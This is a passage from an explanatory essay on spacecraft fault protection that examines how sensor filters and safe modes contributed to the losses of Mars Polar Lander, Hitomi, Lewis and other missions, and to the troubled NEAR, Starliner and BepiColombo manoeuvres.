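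Over the plain, a three-kilometre jump in the reading would almost certainly have come from a broken sensor. After the switch to Atlas, a working sensor was bound to show such a jump on the approach. Draper, an American engineering company, developed the software, but Ujiie said that ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the software changes that followed appear to have worked. But the second lander also crashed, in June 2025. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and traced the crash to the laser rangefinder, which delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last telemetry came from 193 metres up, when the lander was still moving at 42 metres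 per second. A better filter can stop software from discarding good readings, but it can't compensate for a sensor that delivers them too late.

### A touchdown stored in memory

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and nobody heard from it again. NASA had not equipped it to transmit during the descent, so the evidence comes from tests and the software. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The review board had little doubt about this, but it couldn't rule out other causes.

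Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely report contact. In most tests the false signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two contact readings in a row. This was another persistence test, and it was too short. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Between those lengths, it depends on when the signal starts relative to the readings, so a 12-millisecond signal has a 20% chance of covering two and a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance.

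After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, intended for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. JPL's board concluded that the software would have recorded a touchdown in both tests.

The recording alone didn't stop the engines, because the software waited until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres before it acted on any touchdown. But it stored the touchdown as "true", and no instruction changed it back to "false".

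At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was still reporting contact, and if so, it marked that sensor as broken. By then the jolt was a minute in the past and the sensors were reading correctly, so they passed. The software now had a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor and permission to act on it, so it would have shut down the engines at once. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Falling the last 40 metres in Martian gravity, it would have hit the ground at

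√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

which is the board's figure too, and fast enough to destroy it.

The health check tested the sensor when it should have tested the stored value. It worked well for a sensor stuck permanently on. Engineers had tested that case, and the result gave them some confidence in the software. But a sensor that gave a false signal and then recovered would pass the check, and the software would accept the false signal.

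One contributing decision was to have the software start reading the sensors long before it needed them, as a precaution, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused problems on other missions. The system requirements said not to use the touchdown data until the spacecraft was just above the surface, but the software requirements omitted this restriction, so nobody tested it.

Engineers had several chances to catch the error. A leg test on June 16, 1997, revealed the false signals, but the engineers who reviewed the code two weeks later didn't consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors didn't attend. In June 1998 a test of the whole system missed the problem because of a wiring mistake. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists listed a false touchdown signal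 as a possible way to lose the mission, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

The error came to light during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely. The fix was a single line of code that reset the stored value to "false" at each new reading.

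### What should software do when measurements conflict?

Software should mark bad data as invalid rather than replace it with a plausible number. A saturated reading still shows that the true rate is at or above the sensor's limit, but Schiaparelli's software treated the limit as the true rate. A value can also be too large for the format in which software stores it, as happened on Ariane 501.

Software should reject data only when there is evidence against that specific data. Schiaparelli's saturation flag was direct evidence of a bad reading. The jump on Hakuto-R showed only that the laser, the estimate or the assumed terrain was wrong, which was not a good reason to reject the laser's data. Software on Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite lost in 2016, rejected star tracker data in a similar way. A decision to reject a sensor should also expire unless new readings support it, as should a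 stored touchdown signal.

The second step is to widen the uncertainty of every value that depends on the missing data. This can settle many later conflicts without a special rule, because navigation software commonly weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty. If one altitude is accurate to within 10 metres and another to within 1,000, the first gets 10,000 times the weight. If Schiaparelli's software had recorded that its attitude could be wrong by more than 90 degrees, the disagreement with the radar would have pointed to the attitude as the likely error.

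An independent measurement can help decide which source is right, but a second IMU of the same type would have saturated along with the one on Schiaparelli. The follow-up mission was to have two IMUs, and the inquiry board suggested making full use of both but ignoring their data while the parachutes opened.

Finally, the software should test its results against what is physically possible. This needs no extra sensor, and it can catch errors that nobody predicted. Mars Polar Lander could not have been touching the ground while its radar measured 40 metres. Hakuto-R could not have been on the surface and still descending. But these tests only catch errors large enough to give an impossible result. If Schiaparelli's attitude estimate had been wrong by 60 degrees instead of 165, its calculated altitude at 3.7 kilometres would have been 1.85 kilometres, which would have passed the test.

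A test can also take too long. Mars Polar Lander had only 50 milliseconds to stop its engines after a real touchdown, so a slow cross-check could itself have tipped the lander over. Schiaparelli had more time. It was due to land at 14:48:05 after a 30-second burn, so its thrusters started about 44 seconds too early. The software could not reattach the parachute after releasing it, but it could have kept it for a few more seconds while it looked for the error.

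## How has safe mode itself destroyed spacecraft?

A spacecraft in orbit can usually enter safe mode and wait for help, which Schiaparelli could not do during its descent. Engineers rely on safe mode to handle faults they did not foresee, and there is often no backup if it goes wrong. Safe mode played a direct part in the loss of Lewis in 1997, Mars Global Surveyor in 2006, Hitomi in 2016 and Lunar Trailblazer in 2025.

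### Hitomi's false rotation

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on February 17, 2016. It weighed 2.7 tonnes and carried some of its detectors at the end of a boom that unfolded in orbit. It broke apart on March 26. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from the last telemetry and from simulations, and gives all times in Japanese time.

Hitomi calculated its attitude from gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that works out where it is pointing from the positions of stars. Gyroscopes measure how fast a satellite turns, but with a small steady error called the bias. Software adds up the measured rotation to get the attitude, so the error adds up too. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second puts the attitude wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. Hitomi's software estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, and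 then subtracted it:

calculated rotation = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

After each turn to a new target, the software restarted this estimate with a setting that made it settle quickly, leaving more time for observing. But the estimate first jumped to a high value and needed a steady supply of star tracker data to bring it down again. On earlier turns, it had always come back down.

On March 26, Hitomi was due to finish a turn at 03:22, and the Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. At about 04:10 the tracker locked onto stars and the bias estimate jumped. The tracker then lost its lock, and with no more data, the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

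Hitomi wasn't rotating, but the software subtracted 21.7 from a gyroscope reading close to zero and calculated that the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees an hour in the opposite direction. To stop this supposed rotation, it used the reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn a satellite one way by spinning the other way. This made Hitomi turn. When it reached about 22 degrees an hour, the gyroscope reading cancelled out the false bias, and the software calculated that the satellite was still.

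By about 04:14 the star tracker had locked on again and was measuring the true attitude. But the software rejected any tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. The error in that estimate was growing at 21.7 degrees an hour and had passed one degree in less than three minutes, so the tracker had come back slightly too late. As the error kept growing, the software kept rejecting the correct data.

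This limit had a sensible purpose, as the altitude filter on Hakuto-R did. Star trackers sometimes produce noise, and gyroscopes are fairly accurate without them for a while. But the rejection never expired, and the designers relied on people on the ground to intervene if it went on too long.

JAXA counted 19 earlier interruptions in the data from Hitomi's star trackers. It traced four of them, along with the one on March 26, to a setting that left too few bright stars to work with. The setting was still at its default, and the team planned to adjust it after March 26. Because this adjustment was unfinished, the software was using only one of Hitomi's two star trackers.

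### The trigger that the designers left out

As Hitomi rotated, its solar panels turned away from the Sun. It had a Sun sensor that could have detected this, but the sensor measured angles accurately only up to 20 degrees, and normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off. The project team didn't want to risk interrupting good observations with a safe mode trigger based on the sensor, so the designers had the software calculate the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate instead. That estimate was wrong, so the check that relied on it didn't detect the error.

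They also considered two other triggers but adopted neither. One would have responded when the Sun left the sensor's full field of view, at 41 degrees, and the other when the star tracker's data went unused for too long. Controllers were supposed to watch a count of the unused star tracker data, but JAXA found that the project had not communicated this task properly.

The Sun was about 123 degrees off at the last radio contact, which ended at 10:04. At 22 degrees an hour, it would have passed 41 degrees at roughly 06:20. A trigger at that point could have started a gentler safe mode that used the reaction wheels for pointing. According to JAXA, this mode would have switched to the backup attitude computer and reset the false bias, and Hitomi could have recovered without firing a thruster.

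Without these triggers, Hitomi stayed out of safe mode until too much momentum built up in its wheels. The Earth's gravity pulls unevenly on a large satellite, which tends to twist it. The wheels counter this by spinning faster, but their speed is limited, so the satellite must regularly unload some of their momentum. Hitomi did this with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Because the calculated attitude no longer matched the real one, the magnets didn't work effectively, and momentum accumulated. By the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, against a limit of 120.

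Hitomi made three passes over ground stations in the meantime, at 05:49 and 07:31 over Maspalomas in Spain and at 09:52 over Mingenew in Australia. Its telemetry showed the wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures on all three passes. It also showed low power on the first and third; during the second, Hitomi was in the Earth's shadow, where its panels produce no power. But JAXA had not monitored telemetry from its overseas stations since March 17, using them only to measure the satellite's distance. Anyone monitoring the first pass would have had about four hours to act before safe mode began.

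JAXA later concluded that its attitude control requirements included much detail about good observing conditions but little about safety. The designers had treated a needless safe mode as the main risk, and they avoided one. As a result, when safe mode finally started, it was the version that used thrusters.

### Thrusters that pushed the wrong way

When the momentum passed its limit, the software treated this as a failure of wheel control and switched to thrusters. JAXA's report gives two different times for the switch, one during the last contact and the other a few minutes after it, between 10:06 and 10:10.

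In this mode, Hitomi was supposed to switch to its backup computer, gyroscopes, Sun sensor and thrusters, stop any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second, find the Sun, and turn slowly with its panels facing the Sun. That should have solved the original problem, because the backup equipment would have started without the false bias and the satellite was turning at only 0.006 degrees per second.

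The software used a table to convert a desired turn into a firing time for each thruster. The table had 24 numbers, one for each of the four thrusters in each of six directions (both ways around three axes). Six had a minus sign that should not have been there.

In a simplified example from JAXA, the satellite must turn in the negative direction around its z axis, so thrusters 2 and 4 should each fire for 100 units of time. The last step of the calculation subtracts the smallest of the four thrusters' times from all four. This saves fuel without changing the rotation, because firing all four equally produces none.

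| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time from Hitomi's table | Hitomi's time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

When the software commanded a negative turn around this axis, thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead of 2 and 4 and pushed the satellite in the positive direction. Positive commands worked correctly, so every command pushed the satellite the same way. If the satellite was already turning in the positive direction, the software commanded a negative push, but the thrusters sped up the turn, which triggered more negative commands. If it was turning in the negative direction, the thrusters slowed it correctly until it began turning in the positive direction, and then the same thing happened. The signs were wrong for all three axes.

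The table dated from February. Unfolding the boom changed the distribution of Hitomi's mass, so some control settings had to change. On February 25, JAXA and a support company decided to update the thruster settings as well, to match the thrusters' actual performance. Their pre-launch plans did not include this step.

An operator at the company made the table with two software tools. The first produced negative numbers but the second needed positive ones, so the operator had to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator had used both tools before but was new to this task and didn't know about this step. The tools had no manual because they were meant for the experts who had developed and tested the satellite, and nobody had trained the operators to use them.

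A simulation would very likely have exposed the error. One operator verbally asked another to run the simulator but didn't explain that the new thruster settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload, which took place on February 28. The faulty table stayed in memory for 27 days until safe mode used it.

JAXA calculated that the solar panels would snap off at their bases at about 150 degrees per second around the z axis, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. The boom would fail at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis. JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after the switch to thrusters. The US military later tracked 11 pieces, and on April 28 JAXA gave up trying to recover the satellite.

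No telemetry exists from that last half hour, so the thruster stage is an inference, but a strong one. The wheels were close to their limit at the last contact, JAXA knew exactly which table was on board, and in a simulation using that table, the satellite spun faster and faster until its panels broke.

### A safe mode from a different satellite

Lewis was a small Earth-observing satellite that TRW built for NASA. It reached orbit on August 23, 1997, and controllers lost contact with it three days later. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) attributes the loss to a flawed safe mode and to an operations team that relied on it and failed to monitor the satellite.

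TRW had based the control system on the one in its TOMS satellites, which mapped the ozone layer. In safe mode, both systems used thrusters to keep one axis of the satellite pointed at the Sun, but the axis was different in each.

Every rigid object has three main axes at right angles, and for each one a moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being spun around that axis. A spin around the axis with the largest or the smallest moment is stable. A spin around the intermediate axis is not. (If you toss a phone so that it flips top over bottom, it usually also twists sideways in the air.) Call the three moments A, B and C, from smallest to largest. If the object spins at a rate Ω around the middle axis, a small wobble grows exponentially, at a rate

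λ = Ω√((C − B)(B − A) / AC)

With moments in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 and one turn per minute, the wobble grows tenfold about every minute.

Lewis pointed its intermediate axis at the Sun, unlike TOMS, which pointed a stable axis. This could work as long as Lewis did not start to spin around that axis, but its thrusters were probably slightly unequal, so each correction could add a little spin. Safe mode used a single gyroscope unit that measured rotation around only the other two axes. The designers thought they didn't need the third measurement, which is understandable because rolling around the line to the Sun doesn't by itself turn the solar panels away from it.

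As the undetected spin grew, it began to spill into an axis that the gyroscope did measure, and the thrusters fired more and more to counter it. This triggered another protective rule, which shut down the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in any 61.4 seconds, or about 0.4% of the time. TRW had added the rule to save fuel and to stop faulty thrusters from spinning up the satellite, but here it removed the only means of stopping a spin. The software switched to the backup computer and thrusters, but these also fired too much and the rule shut them down.

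With nothing controlling it, Lewis rolled over by up to 90 degrees, until it was spinning around its axis of largest inertia with its solar panels nearly edge-on to the Sun.

TRW had simulated safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours, and the simulated satellite stayed stable. But the simulation came from the TOMS programme and assumed perfectly matched thrusters and no initial spin. It also assumed the final orbit of 523 kilometres, while Lewis was still at about 300 kilometres, where the atmosphere causes more drag. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. After the loss, engineers added unequal thrusters to the simulation, and it reproduced the failure closely. A commercial satellite with a very similar control system was under development at the same time. Its engineers had found this instability, so it already used more than one gyroscope in safe mode.

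Confidence in safe mode also affected staffing. TRW saved money by employing a single crew, even for the first days in orbit. On August 25, the crew found Lewis out of control with its battery 43% discharged. They put it into safe mode, watched it for four hours, and went off duty. NASA's board gives the break as about nine hours in one passage and 12 in others. When the crew came back, Lewis was turning about twice a minute and its battery was 72% discharged. At the next contact they sent three thruster commands to slow the spin, but addressed two of them incorrectly. They never heard from Lewis again, and it burned up on September 28.

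In December 1998, TOMS-EP, a satellite from the family that Lewis had copied, also spun out of control in safe mode. *The Recovery of TOMS-EP* reports that it had entered safe mode six times before without trouble. Each time, the software waited at least ten minutes for the reaction wheels to run down, then used thrusters to give the satellite a slow, stabilising spin. By the seventh entry, friction in the wheels had fallen by more than 60%. The designers had not expected this, since a test wheel on the ground had lost less than 25% in three years. The wheels were therefore still turning after ten minutes, and their leftover momentum made the satellite wobble.

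The wobble exposed a software error that kept TOMS-EP in a temporary mode that used a lot of fuel. Within about six hours, the thrusters had burned almost all of the satellite's remaining 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of fuel and spun it up to 18 degrees per second, 50% faster than Lewis. But the axis pointing at the Sun was the stable one, so the panels stayed in sunlight long enough for engineers to work out a rescue. They slowed the satellite with its electromagnets and had it operating again by the start of 1999.

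This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the choice of axis mattered most. The Lewis board also stressed that TOMS-EP measured rotation around all three axes. But according to Robertson and colleagues, the TOMS-EP safe mode relied on a single two-axis gyroscope, as Lewis's did.

### A battery turned towards the Sun

Mars Global Surveyor had worked for ten years when it went silent on November 2, 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal board, traces the loss to a small correction to the spacecraft's memory.

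The orbiter had two redundant control systems, and operators tried to keep their settings identical. In September 2005, they updated an antenna angle in both but entered it with slightly different precision. The mismatch had no practical effect. When they tried to remove the mismatch in June 2006, they wrote the new value to the wrong memory address. This corrupted two other settings, which disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and changed the direction in which the main antenna would point during an emergency.

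Neither error had any effect for five months, until a routine command on November 2 drove one of the panels against its mechanical stop. Fault protection classified this as a jammed motor and put the orbiter into contingency mode, its version of safe mode.

The only way to aim a stuck panel is to turn the whole spacecraft. Spaceflight Now reported in 2006 that the response turned the orbiter, including the panel, towards the Sun. But the panel wasn't stuck, because the last telemetry showed it moving freely on its backup controller. In the new attitude, sunlight fell directly on one of the two batteries and overheated it.

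A fully charged battery turns further current into heat, so a high temperature is normally a reasonable sign of overcharging. The power software treated the high temperature as overcharging and cut off the charging current on each orbit. The other battery could not power the whole spacecraft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The corrupted setting had also turned the antenna away from the Earth, so controllers could not see what was happening.

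Turning the spacecraft makes sense when a panel really is stuck, and stopping the charge makes sense when a battery really is overfull. But here the turn heated the battery, and that heat triggered the response that stopped the charge. Nobody had designed the contingency attitude with the battery's temperature in mind. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* says the board planned to recommend that other missions check their contingency modes for overheating.

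There is less evidence here than for Hitomi. Controllers had only one 13-minute contact after the alarms began, and it gave no sign of immediate danger. The board calls the memory error the likely cause, and much of the rest of the sequence is a reconstruction.

### Lunar Trailblazer's panels

Lunar Trailblazer was a $72 million mission to map water on the Moon with a small satellite. It launched on February 26, 2025, and contact was lost the next day. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that NASA did not announce the results of its investigation, but released the review board's slides after a freedom of information request.

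NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the satellite's loss to "many erroneous on-board fault management actions" combined with a solar panel error. Safe mode was supposed to turn the panels to the Sun, but it used a fixed value with the wrong sign. As a result, NPR reported, the panels pointed 180 degrees away from the Sun. The other root causes the board identified all involved automatic responses or the state they left the satellite in.

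| Problem | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mode pointed the panels 180 degrees away from the Sun | Sign error in a fixed value | The battery ran down |
| Over-voltage protection ran four times | The limit was too low, and there was no real over-voltage | Unnecessary resets restored the wrong panel position |
| Safe mode and the over-voltage response sent conflicting commands to the panels | The over-voltage response failed to stop safe mode's commands as intended | The main computer restarted |
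| The power system reset itself | Faulty response to errors on its link with the main computer | The radio lost power |
| The radio restarted in the wrong configuration | After a power reset, the software's record of the radio's state was wrong | The satellite could not receive commands or send telemetry |
| Restarts reached a preset limit | Repeated fault responses | Fault management reached what the board calls a "dead-end" |

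The operations team corrected the panels' position at one point but not the value in permanent memory, so each reset turned the panels away again. Later, for about four hours, the team could detect the satellite's carrier signal and had commands ready to turn the panels and fix both safe mode and the over-voltage limit, but the radio could not receive them. The radio came up correctly on its third restart, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it.

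The board found that Lunar Trailblazer could have recovered from any one of these anomalies "given enough time". This judgement was not tested, but it fits the sequence of events. If the panels had pointed the right way, each false reset would have turned them back to the Sun, and the team could have worked on the radio with a charged battery. If the pointing error had been the only fault, the team's correction would probably have lasted. Because the faults occurred together, the pointing error limited the time for a repair while the false alarms and resets blocked it.

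Engineers had come close to finding both of the main errors before launch. A test of the panel motors showed the two panels turning in opposite directions, but someone closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. The project's list of tests it was not supposed to drop included a full test of the panels with the final software, but that test never took place. Lockheed Martin, which built the satellite, loaded a new safe mode configuration just before shipping the satellite, when the panels could no longer move. A power specialist had worked out and documented the correct over-voltage limit, but it never reached the software.

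### What safe mode takes for granted

Safe mode can work without identifying the fault, but it relies on assumptions about the spacecraft, such as which way the thrusters push, which axis is stable, where the panels face and which parts can tolerate sunlight. If one of these is wrong, the spacecraft can still work normally for months, because ordinary operations may never use that value. The first sign of the error is then safe mode failing to handle another fault. The error in Hitomi's table went unnoticed for 27 days, and the bad values on Mars Global Surveyor for five months.

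The assumptions about Hitomi's thruster signs, Lewis's matched thrusters and the direction of Lunar Trailblazer's panels had never passed a realistic test. Ground tests could have caught all three errors, so stricter testing rules are the obvious remedy.

Other assumptions start out true and later become false. Mars Global Surveyor had correct panel limits for most of its ten years. TOMS-EP is a more worrying example, because nobody made a mistake in operating it and its wheels had, if anything, improved. Past successes also offer little assurance. If safe mode fails at random with a fixed probability, six successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 39%, with 95% confidence. The probability isn't fixed if the spacecraft is ageing.

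Safe mode is also prone to hidden errors because of the equipment it uses. Hitomi and TOMS-EP both switched to backup units so that whatever had caused the fault would not also affect safe mode. The reasoning is sound, but it means a spacecraft relies in an emergency on the equipment and settings it has used least. Robertson and colleagues report that TRW later prioritized a simple, robust safe mode over the use of backup units, though they add that the choice is not clear-cut.

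They also recommend using reaction wheels instead of thrusters in safe mode where possible, because wheels limit how much damage an error can do. Each wheel on TOMS-EP could hold 4 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, while the runaway thrusters gave the satellite about 36. Hitomi had a wheel-based mode, but it was useless once the wheels were full.

Software should also enter safe mode less readily when safe mode is unreliable. In the earlier example, where only 3% of alarms were real and each visit to safe mode lost three days of science, entering it was worthwhile if it would save more than about 95 days when the fault was real. Suppose the craft has five years of science left, and each visit has a 1% chance of destroying it. That adds about 18 days to the expected loss from each visit and raises the break-even point from 95 days to about 690. Safe mode is still the right response to a fault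 that would otherwise end the mission, but no longer to many of the smaller faults that justified it before.

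## What happens when protection interrupts a manoeuvre that cannot wait?

The harm from entering safe mode depends on what the spacecraft is doing. Between planets it coasts, and gravity takes it to the same place whether its instruments are on or off. BepiColombo, a European-Japanese mission to Mercury, entered safe mode on September 3, 2026, after dropping the module that had propelled it towards the planet. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* describes how the spacecraft adjusted its attitude, reconfigured itself and then reported to Earth. It stayed on course for Mercury throughout.

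Interrupting an engine burn changes the spacecraft's path, and a burn to enter orbit works only near the planet. A fault report and the reply can take 45 minutes. In that time, a probe passing Mars at five kilometres per second travels about 13,500 kilometres, and it is then too late to restart the engine. A false alarm during the burn can therefore lose the whole mission instead of a few days of science.

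### A burn that lasted a fraction of a second

NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft, NEAR, was approaching the asteroid Eros in December 1998 after almost three years in flight. Eros was moving faster, so NEAR had to speed up in four burns over three weeks to match it. The first and largest burn, on December 20, should have lasted 15 minutes and added 650 metres per second, but the main engine shut down within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reconstructs the events for the review board.

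The software checked whether the engine was pushing in the wrong direction by comparing NEAR's sideways acceleration with a limit of 0.10 m/s². It averaged four readings taken 0.01 seconds apart. When the engine lit, the structure holding it flexed, and the sideways acceleration probably rose above 0.15 m/s². This jolt was normal at ignition, but averaging over 0.04 seconds was not enough to smooth it out.

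The engine had fired in flight only once before, in July 1997. That burn produced a very similar jolt, but nobody recognised its significance. The jolt could also get stronger as the tanks emptied, because the same push accelerates a lighter craft more.

The abort alone didn't have to delay the mission for long. The team had already loaded commands for a backup burn the next day and had planned for later dates too. But the abort also triggered a 34-second script to put NEAR into safe mode, and that script was missing a command.

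During the burn, NEAR controlled its attitude with thrusters. The missing command should have handed control back to the reaction wheels. Without it, the software used the large thrusters to begin a 19-degree turn towards the Sun. Simulations suggest that the thrusters set NEAR turning at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds, the script cut power to them. The wheels took over but could not stop the turn in time, and the solar panels swung past the Sun. Controllers lost the signal 37 seconds after the abort.

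NEAR now had more momentum than its wheels could absorb. In deep space, a spacecraft sheds excess momentum by firing its thrusters, a manoeuvre called a momentum dump. The thrusters first needed 30 minutes to warm up. During that time, the software mistakenly reported a wheel at maximum speed as stationary. This made the momentum look safe and restarted the warm-up timer, which extended the wait to 37 minutes.

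When the first dump ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds. The attitude software was still set to use them, so it fired them to turn NEAR back towards the Sun. This added momentum again and triggered a second dump. When the second dump ran past its five-minute limit, another rule switched to a backup attitude unit, which started with the normal settings and gave control to the wheels.

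In simulations, NEAR recovered soon after the switch, but the real spacecraft kept dumping momentum. The software switched between its two attitude units five times, until a rule against endless switching took effect. This rule also removed the time limit on dumps. The longest later dump lasted over 1,000 seconds, and most of the fuel loss probably happened in this period.

Hoffman and colleagues could not fully explain why the dumps continued. The battery had run low within an hour of the abort, so the power system switched off the data recorders, which erased their contents. The board's engineers ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but none of the errors explained why the dumps continued. The engineers came closest to reproducing the dumps by adding noise to the gyroscopes, which had entered a coarse mode meant for fast rotation. But the noise had to be seven to ten times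 stronger than the level measured on the real gyroscopes.

Contact returned after 27 hours, with NEAR stable and its battery full. It had made 15 momentum dumps and lost about 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 metres per second. Its speed had changed by only about 12 metres per second because the craft was tumbling, so its thrusters pushed in many directions and the pushes largely cancelled out.

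NEAR flew past Eros on December 23 and took more than 1,000 pictures. A 24-minute burn on January 3 put it on course to return on February 14, 2000, 13 months late and with little or no fuel to spare. NEAR could catch up because Eros was moving only about one kilometre per second faster. A probe that misses its burn at a planet usually leaves much faster and gets no second chance.

The board found that the onboard protection did everything its designers intended. It kept the battery from draining completely, but it may also have prolonged the trouble. The board thought that without the script error, NEAR could probably have used a backup burn and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. If so, the faulty response to the false alarm caused the 13-month delay, and the alarm alone would have delayed the mission by days.

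The 1997 version of the script contained the missing command. The board couldn't establish when or why it disappeared, though the team had since moved to a new scripting tool and had to transfer some scripts by hand. Before the burn, the team simulated a successful burn but not an aborted one. When engineers simulated aborts afterwards, the missing command caused trouble every time.

### Five thrusters on the way to the space station

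Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed flight in June 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Its software disables a thruster that performs outside set limits, for example by producing too little thrust or building it up too slowly. As Starliner approached the International Space Station on June 6, the software disabled five thrusters.

NASA's investigation report came out in February 2026. According to the passages in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the capsule could no longer move forward to the station and had weaker control of rotation about two of its three axes. It could not dock unless some of the thrusters started working again. The summary that SpaceQ (2026) reproduces links the loss of control directly to fault protection and describes five thrusters that "triggered fail off FDIR".

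Controllers kept Starliner more than 200 metres from the station while they worked on the problem. They test-fired the disabled thrusters one at a time and restored four of the five. SpaceNews reported that the capsule docked more than an hour late.

Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station* gives Wilmore's account that NASA waived its flight rules after two thrusters failed, and that two more then failed. Under the usual rules, the crew would have abandoned the docking. NASA's report supports the decision to continue, because backing off or returning to Earth immediately could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. NASA (2026) still placed the episode in its most serious class of mishap.

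Later tests pointed to a real loss of thrust, although the alarms had at first looked false. Just after the docking, Mark Nappi, Boeing's programme manager, said that refiring the thrusters had proved they worked, and blamed the conditions in the software. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) describes a Teflon part that swelled as it heated up and obstructed the propellant. The 2026 report lists this among the probable causes, along with oxidiser vaporising in the system and heavy firing demands from the guidance software. The thrusters were therefore probably underperforming, as the monitors indicated, but four of them still worked well enough for docking.

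Disabling an overheated thruster is reasonable, since it stops the thruster from getting hotter. Steve Stich, who ran NASA's side of the programme, said the thrusters worked well when commands didn't overheat them. But the harm from disabling one depends on how many are left. Suppose a capsule has four thrusters that push it forward and needs two of them. It can lose the first two with little effect, but disabling a third takes away forward control, and a thruster at 60% of its normal thrust is much more useful than a disabled one. The remaining thrusters may also have to fire more often, which heats them too.

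A rule that examines each thruster separately can't account for how many still work in each direction. The software could instead count them and stop disabling thrusters when only the minimum number remain. The space shuttle Challenger's engine monitors had posed the same problem in 1985.

NASA disabled the automatic thruster shut-off for Starliner's return without its crew in September 2024. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the burn to leave orbit, but they kept working and the capsule landed safely. Stich did not immediately know whether the software would otherwise have turned them off, so the landing doesn't show that the change was necessary. A separate thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, which left only one backup for control in that direction. According to the 2026 report, losing that backup too would have killed any crew aboard.

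### BepiColombo's short burn

BepiColombo reached Mercury on November 21, 2026, and fired its four thrusters at 18:24 UTC, 635 kilometres above the surface, for a planned 37-minute burn. Controllers could not follow the burn because the spacecraft had lost contact with Earth about an hour and a half earlier, when it turned to its burn attitude (Parsonson, 2026, *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*). When the signal came back, BepiColombo was in safe mode. *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (Emily B, 2026) puts the achieved change in velocity at 77% of the plan.

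ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) traces the problem to a software glitch, but ESA has not said how the glitch ended the burn. It may have triggered safe mode, which then stopped the thrusters, or it may have stopped the thrusters first, which then triggered safe mode. On December 2, Emily B reported that ESA and Airbus, the lead manufacturer, were still working to fully understand the fault. BepiColombo counts as a self-inflicted failure only if they find that fault protection cut the burn short.

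The damage was small in any case. BepiColombo entered a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one. The size of an orbit grows with its period to the power of two thirds, so the new orbit is larger by a factor of

(75 / 58)^(2/3) ≈ 1.19

or about 19%. ESA has adapted the remaining burns without adding any. As of early December, its two science orbiters were still due to separate on December 9–10.

This resilience comes from the way BepiColombo arrived. A conventional mission approaches a planet quickly and needs one large burn to be captured. BepiColombo used the Sun's gravity to arrive more slowly, so it needed only a small burn. No mission had tried this technique at another planet, and planners chose it partly to avoid depending on a single burn.

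The burn was small, judging by a test on September 24 in which the same thrusters fired for 8 minutes and 42 seconds and changed the spacecraft's speed by 11.4 metres per second. At that rate, a 37-minute burn would change it by about 48 metres per second, and the missing 23% would be about 11. NEAR, by comparison, lost almost all of a 650-metre-per-second burn.

BepiColombo also spreads the rest of its descent over many burns. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Frank Budnik, the mission's flight dynamics manager, as saying that "each new manoeuvre is based on the previous ones." The later burns can therefore make up the shortfall from the first.

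### How to keep a burn going

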